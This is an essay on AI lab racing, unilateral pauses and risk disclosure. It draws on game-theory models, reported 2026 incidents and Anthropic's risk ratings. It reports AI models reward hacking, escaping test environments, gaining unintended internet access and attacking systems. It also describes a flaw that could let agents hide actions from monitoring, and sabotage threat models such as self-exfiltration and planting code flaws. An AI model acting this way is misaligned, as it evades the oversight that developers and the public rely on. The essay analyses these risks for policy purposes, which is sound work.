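When D is between 375 and 800, whether a lab should pause depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. It should pause only if it thinks that probability is at least 89% when D is 400, 55% when D is 500, and 13% when D is 700. So the same reassurance from a rival could be far too weak at 400 but more than enough at 700.

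Suppose one lab promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results. If nobody acts on the results, the numbers in the table don't change, and neither does the lab's choice. A promise to pause works better if the lab would lose a lot by breaking it. With D at 200 and a rival that is racing, the lab will keep its promise only if it would lose more than 30 by breaking it. So far, labs have lost little by weakening their promises.

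Suppose one lab could somehow make a promise to pause that it can't break. With D at 500, its rival now gets 22.5 by pausing and 10 by racing, so the rival pauses too, and the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 5%. With D at 200, the rival still races and takes the whole prize, and the chance of disaster falls only to 15%. A promise by one lab can therefore be very effective in a race, provided that the other lab believes it and fears disaster enough. But if D is 200 for one lab and 500 for the other, the first is careless enough to race whatever the other does, so the more careful lab races too.

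D also includes only what the lab itself would lose. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a company may give too little weight to catastrophes because it can't pay for more damage than its assets cover. A lab could act as if D were 200 even when the harm to everyone else is thousands of times greater. Lab staff presumably also care about staying alive and not killing people, which raises D, but the size of this effect probably varies a lot between labs.

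### What makes a lab more willing to hold back

Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, were asking how companies could avoid a race to the bottom on safety. By "cooperating" they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies can do that and still compete on everything else. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each matches a number in the two-lab example:

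| Factor | In the example | What could improve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | The chance a lab gives to its rival pausing | Evidence about the rival's conduct |
| Shared upside | 47.5 − 0.05D if both pause | Customers who pay more for safety |
| Low exposure | −0.15D for a lone pauser | Customers who stay with the careful lab |
| Low advantage | 85 − 0.15D for a lone racer | Fines and lawsuits |
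| Shared downside | 40 − 0.20D if both race | Fines, lawsuits, and proof of how bad a disaster would be |

The table suggests that publishing information can have some effect on racing. Customers can pay more for a safer model only if they know which one is safer, so information about safety can change what a lab earns. It can also persuade a rival lab that it had underestimated the danger. But customers mostly care about harm to themselves, while a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

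Promises to let outsiders test models have a similar weakness. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said that testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as requirements to fix what testers find and ways to tell people outside the company about a failed test. If a lab can release a model that fails a test, the test doesn't make racing less attractive.

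Two examples from other industries fit the idea that promises need a penalty behind them, though two are too few to settle the question. Drug companies also make money by being first, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they don't race to the bottom is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive. They also compare two schemes in which companies police themselves, and note that the nuclear industry's inspection programme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose sanctions.

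If one company shows that it trusts another more or less than before, the other has reason to respond in kind. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise may therefore have made other labs less willing to hold back, even if they had never based any plans on the promise.

The two-lab example is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because the labs choose only once. Real labs make this choice repeatedly, so they can reward a rival that holds back and retaliate against one that doesn't. This works less well if AI progress becomes very fast. A lab that expects a few months of automated research to decide the race has little reason to worry about retaliation afterwards.

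### When knowing more makes the race worse

A lab can also take more or less care without stopping altogether. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically, with several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

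A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

The answer depends on what the teams know. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or total safety if that comes to more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. And if everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins with a safety level equal to its lead over the second team, divided by e. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

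| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Fewer teams and less enmity make the race safer, as expected. More surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes it more dangerous. When every team knows all the capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. A strong team that knows only its own capability takes more care, because it will probably win anyway. Teams that don't know even their own capabilities have no reason to think the race is close, so they see little to gain from cutting their precautions slightly.

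There is an exception when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking. It can then be safer for everyone if all teams know everything than if each team knows only about itself. With two teams, and with enmity (e) and the importance of skill (μ) both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when both teams know everything and 78% when each knows only about itself.

This can be consistent with the idea that openness builds trust, because the two papers are about different information. Armstrong and colleagues discuss knowledge of how capable each team is, while Askell and colleagues discuss knowledge of what a company intends and does. A lab could show its rivals that it has paused without telling them how good its best model is. The two kinds of information can't be fully separated, since a team that wants an agreement with its rivals may need to know roughly how capable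 they are, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

The safest column in the table isn't a realistic option, because labs in 2026 test their own models constantly and can use each other's products, so they know a good deal about who is ahead. The realistic choice is between the other two columns, which differ much less in safety. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, while AI companies may keep competing for the lead indefinitely. The finding is a reason to be careful about promises to publish capability data, but it isn't strong enough to rule them out.

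### Leads and cheap safeguards

The argument about racing is weakest when a lab loses little ground by being safe, as when it has a comfortable lead. In the Armstrong model, a team that knows its lead is at least as large as e takes no risks, because the second team wouldn't find it worthwhile to cut enough corners to catch up. A lab in that position can give up some of its lead for safety without any help from its rivals.

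It is less clear whether any lab is in that position. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. But a lab's lead over its nearest rival is what matters, so being ahead of every lab except Anthropic does little to help OpenAI.

A lab has more reason to adopt a safeguard alone if the safeguard removes a lot of risk and gives up little ground. In the two-lab example, a lone pauser loses the entire prize, and pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does only if D is above 800. Suppose a safeguard removes as much risk as a full pause but leaves the lab with 45 of the prize and its less careful rival with 55. D then only has to be above 35. The large drop depends on the safeguard removing that much risk. If it gave up a tenth as much ground as a full pause but also removed only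 a tenth as much risk, D would have to be above about 755. So a lab gains little by scaling down its precautions, and much more by finding ones that remove a lot of risk for each week of delay.

Some safeguards seem worth the time and computing power they take. Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell a model which systems it may touch, and to check before every test that the environment has no unintended internet access. Neither takes much time. OpenAI uses automated monitors to track its models' reasoning and actions during training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is a large increase, but a much smaller sacrifice than dropping out of the race.

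Some safety work may help a lab compete. Models learn partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which they earn rewards for succeeding at tasks. If a task has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks with such loopholes, and in simulations it became willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. A model that cheats is also presumably worse at doing what customers want. In April 2026, before its incidents became public, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main RL tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair, without waiting for any other lab.

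### The pauses of August and September 2026

If no lab could afford to slow down alone, one wouldn't expect to see labs doing it. In the summer of 2026 both leading labs did:

| Lab | What it stopped | For how long | When it resumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | RL training of its newest models intended for release | Two weeks | By 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Not disclosed | 28 August |
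| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Not disclosed | By 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks | Mostly by 31 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | 1 October |

OpenAI's August pauses followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the large run had restarted, though the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which its president called a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra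 debuts* (2026). OpenAI says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but the company evidently kept its place at the frontier.

Anthropic paused some AI training after discovering its own incidents. It told Axios that it needed the time to set up live monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Some high-risk tasks were still on hold at the end of August, awaiting manual review.

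The September pause began after an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

These pauses made OpenAI's systems safer without anyone else's cooperation. In September the company had AI agents attack its own defences, and they escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed. In a separate review, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found further flaws, including one that could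 have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

There is no public sign that any lab slowed down because another had paused. However, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, which led it to report its incidents and then pause. This is one case, and Anthropic may also have feared that someone else would find the incidents first, but it suggests that sharing information about a danger can change a rival's behaviour even while labs are racing.

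The timing of OpenAI's announcements also gave the pauses little chance to influence rivals. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause after it had ended. It announced the September pause while it was still going on, but resumed on 1 October and didn't say so until 23 October. During those three weeks, another lab deciding whether to hold back might have thought that OpenAI was still holding back. If a lab wants its pause to make others more willing to pause, it has to say when the pause starts, what it covers and when it ends, preferably in a way that others can check.

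These pauses show that a lab can stop briefly, but they are weak evidence of whether one would stop for six months while a close rival carried on. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She thought the aim should be "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her comments, said there was no assurance that either company would take enough time and predicted that market pressure would affect how long the efforts lasted. That caution seems right, because each pause lasted only days or weeks, followed an embarrassing incident, and left the company's products on sale. Anthropic's November delay is a somewhat better test because no incident forced it, but it is also short.

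### Does a lone pause only change who leads?

Anthropic argued for dropping its promise because a lab that pauses alone hands the lead to a less careful one. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported this argument alongside OpenAI's decision in August to slow down Astra, which the article described as possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. In the two-lab example, a pause by one lab lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%. If Anthropic is right, the chance would stay at 20% or rise.

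How much racing weakens one lab's commitment depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from whichever lab first builds an extremely powerful system, as in the Armstrong model, then only the winner's precautions matter, and a careful lab that drops out of the race achieves nothing. But the incidents of 2026 happened while several labs were still competing at the frontier. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a safer test environment at OpenAI would have prevented the attack whatever Anthropic or Google was doing. When any lab can cause the harm, each lab that takes more care reduces the total risk.

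The argument also depends on the new leader being less careful than the old one. If Anthropic paused and an equally careful lab overtook it, Anthropic would lose money, but the world would be no worse off. And the pause has to be long enough to change which lab leads, and two weeks usually isn't.

The argument about losing the lead is strongest against long, open-ended pauses. Short pauses to fix known problems make sense for one lab. Anthropic's conduct fits this narrower version of the argument. In August it distinguished between putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions and guarding against a race to the bottom across the industry. It was already doing some of the first, and it wanted the second to come from coordination with government and the other labs.

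#### China

Axios reports that many people in American labs and government fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, because Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. President Trump made a version of this argument in September when he ruled out "putting on brakes". He said people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

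If the lead is that large, that is a reason to think the United States has room to slow down somewhat. Alberto argues that the West could slow down without losing its dominance because China is too far behind. If open-weight models are catching up quickly, there is less room. Either way, a two-week pause by one American lab would put a Chinese lab in front only if the gap were already about two weeks and every other American lab were also behind. If OpenAI paused, Anthropic would be much better placed to benefit than any lab in China.

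A slowdown of a year or more across all the American labs would be much riskier, because trust between the US and China is low. When Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development, as Alberto recounts. In the two-lab example, that kind of suspicion would keep both sides racing even when a disaster would harm each of them several times more than winning the prize would benefit them.

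How much ground the United States would lose depends partly on how Chinese labs make progress. Companies that are behind can save effort by building on the leader's research, which Askell and colleagues list among the advantages of not being first. If Chinese labs rely heavily on copying American advances, they would slow down too when those advances stopped, but if they mostly make their own discoveries, they would keep their pace and the gap would close faster.

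## Saying publicly what risks a lab is taking

A lab that can't afford to pause alone can still say how dangerous it thinks its work is. Saying so uses almost no computing power and delays no model. Under one proposal, a lab would state four things as an institution, in plain terms and in its own name:

- it is trying to build a technology that could kill very many people;
- how likely it thinks that is;
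- why it is going ahead anyway;
- what it would have to see before it stopped.

A lab might say publicly that it is building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a human can, because less careful rivals would otherwise build it first. It might add that it wishes it didn't have to, and that it would strongly consider stopping if it saw certain evidence that outsiders could also check.

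In an online discussion of the idea, one participant drafted a sample page for an imaginary lab, with invented numbers. The lab's leaders estimate a roughly 10% chance that AI kills more than a billion people, and a roughly 3% chance that the lab's own AI does so within five years. They also estimate a 10% chance that an AI takes over a large part of the world mostly by itself, and a 3% chance that AI helps terrorists kill more than a billion people. The lab would link to this page whenever it used terms like "catastrophe" or "AI safety", because these terms are vague on their own.

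The participant who drafted the sample statement would be equally satisfied with an optimistic one. If one lab published a risk estimate of 10% and another published 0.01%, everyone could see that they disagreed and could ask each for its reasons.

When a lab publicly explains the risks it is taking, only a statement of what would make it stop could be a commitment, and labs tend to leave that out. OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains why the company is building AGI and says that stopping forever is neither possible nor desirable, but it doesn't say what would make OpenAI stop.

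### How a statement could reduce risk

The main hope is that voters and officials would learn what people inside the labs believe and demand rules that bind every lab at once. In the two-lab example, a large enough fine for racing would make both labs pause, which one lab's promise often can't do.

Knowing about the risks doesn't reliably lead people to act on them. Amodei has been giving alarming odds in interviews since 2023, and Congress still hasn't passed a law. Perhaps people discount a figure from an interview as one man's opinion, or as marketing. An official statement from a lab would be harder to dismiss, especially if it named the conditions under which the lab would stop, but the record so far suggests that it would be more likely to help an existing campaign for regulation than to start one.

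Disclosure can also help people prepare, even if no law follows. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued in 2025 that biosecurity experts and officials need to hear immediately when a lab learns that its model can explain new routes to biological weapons. The experts it cited wanted labs to publish their projections of risk over the coming months and years, and what they were doing about it. A headline number, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe, matters more for politics, but a public health agency can do very little with it. To prepare defences, the agency needs more detail, such as a forecast that models will soon help novices make a pathogen.

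Writing down the reasons for racing could also change what the lab does. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, wants labs to state in advance the conditions under which they would leave the race. For example, a lab might leave if its lead grew so large that it no longer needed to hurry, or if the lab or its rivals changed in a way that made a rival's victory less bad. He doesn't think a lab could realistically send everyone home, but it could shift its effort from building more intelligent models to making existing ones more reliable.

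Saunders also wants labs to keep checking whether they are really in a race. A competitor that is close behind only because it copies the leader might not be able to overtake it. If a lab says it has to hurry because of China, he thinks it should rely on people who are tracking Chinese data centres rather than on a general fear of China. Publishing the reason lets outsiders test it too.

### Objections and replies

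Leaders of labs already say much of this aloud, but a page on a lab's website would still add something, because what they say depends on who is asking. A reader's reply to an essay by Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe describes a Senate hearing in May 2023. Sam Altman had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A senator asked him about this but steered the question towards jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, objected that this wasn't Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

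The reader called this a lie of omission, which seems a little harsh given how the senator put the question. But senators would have learned more from a page that OpenAI's leaders had already agreed on. The same reader noted that Amodei's own Senate testimony left out the odds of 10–25% he had implied on a podcast.

#### Customers and regulators

A company might not want to buy from a lab that says its products have a 10% chance of killing a billion people, particularly if a rival with similar products calls such statements fearmongering. Regulators might also target the first lab to disclose its risks.

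Limited evidence suggests that speaking openly about risk doesn't drive away many customers. Amodei's public odds of catastrophe don't seem to have lost Anthropic much business, and Meta didn't obviously benefit when Yann LeCun, for years its chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears. An official company statement might frighten customers more than an interview does, but there seems to be little reason to expect a large difference.

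A participant in the discussion of the original proposal asked whether any company had ever faced stricter rules than its competitors because it had called for regulation. Nobody offered an example. California's suit against OpenAI comes closest, but the disclosures it cites were about an attack that had already happened. A lab's opinion about the future gives a court much less evidence, though the lab's lawyers may still worry that a plaintiff will quote the 10% figure.

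Labs could publish their risk estimates on the same day so that none has to go first. Each would face the same press coverage, and none could present itself as the only safe supplier. Competition law might complicate this, and a lab that expected to gain from staying silent could refuse to join. But the labs would only need to agree on a date and a list of questions, not on the estimates themselves.

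#### False precision

Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so an estimate such as "a 10% risk of catastrophe" is a judgement, which readers may mistake for a measurement. A lab can make that mistake less likely by giving a range, saying how much its staff disagree, and explaining what would change the estimate.

A lab that describes a risk in words instead of numbers still makes a judgement about its size, but readers can't see what that judgement is. One reader could take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. Some scientists on the wartime atomic bomb project worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, and did calculations that ruled this out. Saunders thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high to go ahead. He and a lab could therefore agree that a risk was "low" but disagree about whether to take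 it.

### Risk reports and safety cases

Outsiders can learn what a lab believes from its numerical risk estimate, but they need the evidence to decide whether to believe it too. A lab can present its evidence as a safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough, or as a risk report, which gathers the evidence for and against danger. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues for the risk report.

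Under Redwood's version, a lab would publish everything significant it knows about its current and near-future risk. That includes cases where its models misbehaved, security failures, mistakes that could matter later, whether it followed its own safety rules, and what relevant staff think. The lab would also have to list the risks it lacks the evidence to rule out. It would have to judge which evidence matters, but it wouldn't have to assess the overall level of risk.

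Redwood doesn't expect labs to produce serious safety cases for the worst risks. It worries that staff who have to argue that a model is safe will start thinking like advocates, especially in a company that would go ahead even if the argument failed. Checking whether labs followed their own policies wouldn't be enough either, because those policies are weak and vague.

The main counterargument is that a lab that imposes a risk on everyone should have to show that the risk is acceptable. Evidence will probably be thin, and labs can avoid looking for unfavorable evidence. Thin evidence would let a lab continue if others had to prove its model dangerous, but would count against going ahead if the lab had to prove the model safe.

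Redwood agrees that developers should carry the burden. It expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws wouldn't be enough to make anyone act. It suggests that a lab could include a safety case in its risk report, where others can criticise it, and should say openly when it can no longer make a convincing one.

This seems like the right compromise while no regulator can refuse permission. If a government gains that power, the argument about the burden of proof will be much stronger, and the safety case should probably become a condition for release rather than a chapter of the report.

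#### Redaction and review

A full risk report would contain trade secrets and perhaps instructions for doing harm. Redwood wants labs to publish a narrow policy on what they may cut, and to flag any cut that makes the risk harder to judge. Outside experts with no financial stake in the lab would read the full report. They would say publicly whether the lab had followed its policy, whether the cuts removed important evidence of danger, and whether they had seen enough to judge. Ideally, outsiders based inside the lab would write the report.

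All this would be expensive, so Redwood suggests that labs pilot it now and adopt the full version later. One possible trigger for the full version is AI making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. If METR's November finding about Anthropic measured roughly the same thing, Anthropic has already passed that point. Redwood is also sympathetic to starting the full version once a lab can't confidently rule out catastrophe, and it thinks no frontier lab can do so now.

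### What Anthropic's ratings measure

Anthropic published a pilot risk report in October 2025, along with one review by other Anthropic staff and another by METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the report as practice for later obligations. They removed text that could help people misuse models, and commercially sensitive text when they thought publishing it would have too little public benefit. According to Anthropic (2025), both sets of reviewers saw the removed text and were asked whether removing it was appropriate. This is close to what Redwood recommends, although Anthropic still wrote the report itself.

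The first full report followed in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models together, including those it uses only internally, and it considers the safeguards as well as what the models can do. It rates four threats:

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A model sabotages the organisation using it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and upsets the balance of power, or escapes control | Very low |
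| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new ones, potentially far deadlier than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

For each threat, Anthropic considers both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the danger its models add to what other companies' models already pose. Absolute risk is the danger the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose five labs sell equally dangerous models that a terrorist could use. The marginal risk from each might be close to zero, because the terrorist could use another lab's model instead, even though the absolute risk is high. A lab that reported only marginal risk could therefore call itself safe even if the industry as a whole was very dangerous.

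Anthropic has rated misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, more often than any other threat. It does so in risk reports, in updates to them, and in the system cards that it publishes with new models:

| Date | Document | Rating of misalignment or sabotage risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Pilot report | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Risk report | Very low but not negligible |
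| April 2026 | Update for Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | System card | Very low |
| August 2026 | Risk report | Low |
| September 2026 | System card | Low |

The rise in August followed the discovery that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's individual claims still pointed to a very low risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. So the new rating mostly reflects doubt about Anthropic's argument rather than a new estimate of how badly the models behave.

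#### How Anthropic reaches a rating

In the August report, Anthropic breaks misalignment risk into types. For each type, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm to expect if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would miss. It looks at eight routes to disaster, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer, planting flaws in code for later models to exploit, or quietly doing bad work on safety research.

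Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, a 1 in 10 chance that the tendency would lead to catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 1 in 5 chance that monitoring would miss it. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 5,000.

The factors aren't independent, though. Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they think and do. This claim supports both the confidence in monitoring and the low probability of a hidden tendency, since Anthropic has looked for one and not found it. If the claim is wrong, the chance of a hidden tendency might be 1 in 10 and the chance of missing it 4 in 5. The risk would then be 1 in 125, 40 times as high. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail along with this one.

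Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts some of the evidence. Much of it comes from tests, and a model that was good at hiding things might also recognise a test. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble in real use, since Claude had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions in one set of tests before Anthropic noticed.

That episode also weakens an argument that METR had accepted. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage case for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but a lack of known incidents is reassuring only if someone would have spotted them.

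#### Two ratings with weak support

In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", largely because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all the work involved. METR concluded in its review (2026) that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this rating and hadn't been rigorous enough, including in how it interpreted a survey about the model's use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) identified that survey, of 16 staff, as the main basis for the rating.

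By August the rating was "low". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic was less confident in this rating because models were getting near-perfect scores on its best tests.

The rating for known biological weapons was wrong for a simpler reason. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) that Anthropic uses on its more capable models didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on those models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic has since revised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

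The filters had been off for about nine months when Anthropic published that rating, and no reader could have known. A reviewer might not have caught the problem either, since Anthropic itself hadn't. But Anthropic later published a correction, which it might not have done if it had never published the rating. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, changed his mind partly because of how many mistakes Anthropic disclosed when it could have kept them quiet.

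The August report received less outside scrutiny than the pilot. In its policy, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public review by outsiders, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but hadn't by the time the report came out. METR's new access to Anthropic may fill this gap.

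### A "low" risk and a one-in-four chance

Anthropic calls the risk low while its chief executive gives one-in-four odds of things going very badly. These aren't estimates of the same thing:

| | Whose AI | What goes wrong | Over what period | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, 2025 | Everyone's | The future goes "really, really badly" | No end date | 1 in 4 |
| Sample statement (invented) | The lab's own | More than a billion people die | Five years | 3% |
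| Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic's own | Misaligned models contribute to a catastrophe | Models in existence by 15 July 2026 | "Low" |

A lab could honestly report that current risk is low while forecasting a high risk over the next few years. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% in the first half-year and doubles every half-year after that. In each of its first four half-yearly reports, the lab would report a current risk below 1%, which many people would call low. But the chance of a catastrophe at some point in four years would be about 23%, with most of that risk in the final year. Real risk may not grow this way. The example shows only that a lab can issue several reassuring reports even when the forecast is frightening, and that someone who read only those reports would get little warning.

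That is why the lack of projections matters. The August report covers misalignment in existing models, including an unreleased one called Model 2, and how they might corrupt their successors. Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to add where it expects future risks to come from and whether its defences are on schedule. Transformer's experts made much the same request in 2025. A passing remark about the future can easily mislead. One sentence in Anthropic's April update seemed to claim that the company could see how to fix alignment failures in general. After criticism, Anthropic narrowed the claim to the failures it had already found in Mythos Preview.

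The ratings also leave out a large part of what a lab might contribute to the one in four. Anthropic says in the February report that its work may speed up other developers, who might have weaker safeguards. They can copy its models, learn from leaks, or raise money more easily because Anthropic has shown that AI is profitable. Anthropic thinks it's unclear whether faster progress is better or worse overall, because it leaves less time for safety research and regulation but may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. The company calls this a "meaningful" caveat to its low ratings, which seems fair, though perhaps too mild.

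#### Why Anthropic goes on, and what would make it stop

The February report comes closer than most company documents to explaining why a lab continues its work. Anthropic believes that staying at the frontier lets it put effort into beneficial uses, show that safety practices are affordable, and speak to governments with more authority. Anthropic concludes that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test".

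Saunders sets a much higher standard for such a test. He would assess harms and benefits with equal rigour, have independent people review the case, and ask for benefits perhaps ten times as large as the harms, in case the calculations are wrong. Anthropic doesn't attempt anything like this. It lists benefits such as discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and software tools for scientists, but doesn't estimate what they are worth against a small chance of global catastrophe. The company says it may discuss the benefits in more detail if the risks rise, and by August they had risen, at least on its own scale.

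Conditions for stopping are the least detailed part of these disclosures. Anthropic says that it doesn't see its position at the frontier as something to preserve "at all costs", but doesn't say what would lead it to give that position up. Its remaining promises to delay don't depend on these ratings. When the misalignment rating went up in August, Axios reported that the company wasn't slowing development broadly. A lab could fill this gap in a sentence or two by naming the rating at which it would stop training more capable models, or at least the rating at which it would ask its board to decide whether to stop.

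### Saying that a saner world would stop

Some critics want labs and their staff to go further and say that a saner world wouldn't be building this technology yet. Leahy and Gabe argued in 2023 that all progress towards AGI should already have stopped, and that otherwise there was a more than 10% chance of everyone dying. They said many lab leaders privately agree that progress should stop in a saner world but won't say so publicly because it would hurt their ability to race, which Leahy and Gabe called lying.

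The claim about private conversations is hard to check, but the demand makes sense because a government can't tell from a probability alone what the lab wants. A lab that publishes a figure of 10% might want help, or might just want to impress people. If it adds that it would prefer everyone to stop, politicians can no longer assume that the whole industry would fight them. Each lab would also learn that its rivals might accept a halt, which matters in the range of the two-lab example where a lab pauses only if it expects the other to.

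Several readers objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Similarly, a person can think that an ideal society would pause and still support a weaker safety policy. That seems right, as long as they don't hide the first view when asked. Another reader wondered whether most people at the labs even think an ideal society would pause. If they don't, honest disagreement will look like concealment under a norm that everyone must declare that view.

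OpenAI's essay suggests the doubt is reasonable, since it presents AGI mainly as desirable. A lab with that attitude shouldn't say it wishes it didn't have to build AGI, but it could still say what probability of disaster it accepts in exchange for the benefits.

Bagiński and Buteau direct their version of the demand mainly at individuals. They think that people who join labs out of concern about extinction should publicly support a ban on AGI and say that a saner world would coordinate not to build such systems until it knew how to do so safely. These employees could do this without resigning or calling their employer reckless, by presenting themselves as willing to cooperate if enough others do and determined to win otherwise. The lab employees' Pacing the Frontier petition is milder because it concerns the pace of development, not whether to build the technology at all.

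Bagiński and Buteau ask less of the lab. They propose that it let staff say these things without official retaliation, and that influential employees who can't get that policy adopted say so publicly. A lab can adopt this policy even if its leaders think a ban would be a mistake. It also wouldn't have to agree on a single official probability, because outsiders could hear the range of views from its staff.

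## Publishing measurements of progress inside labs

Outsiders mostly can't see how fast a lab's models are improving, which makes a rating such as "low" less informative to them. Labs use their strongest models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. The attack on Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a large jump between two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

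A fixed delay between internal use and release hides more of a lab's progress as that progress speeds up. Suppose a lab releases each model four months after first using it internally. If the length of task its models can handle doubles every year, the released models can handle tasks about 20% shorter than the internal ones can. If it doubles every two months, the released models can handle tasks only a quarter as long.

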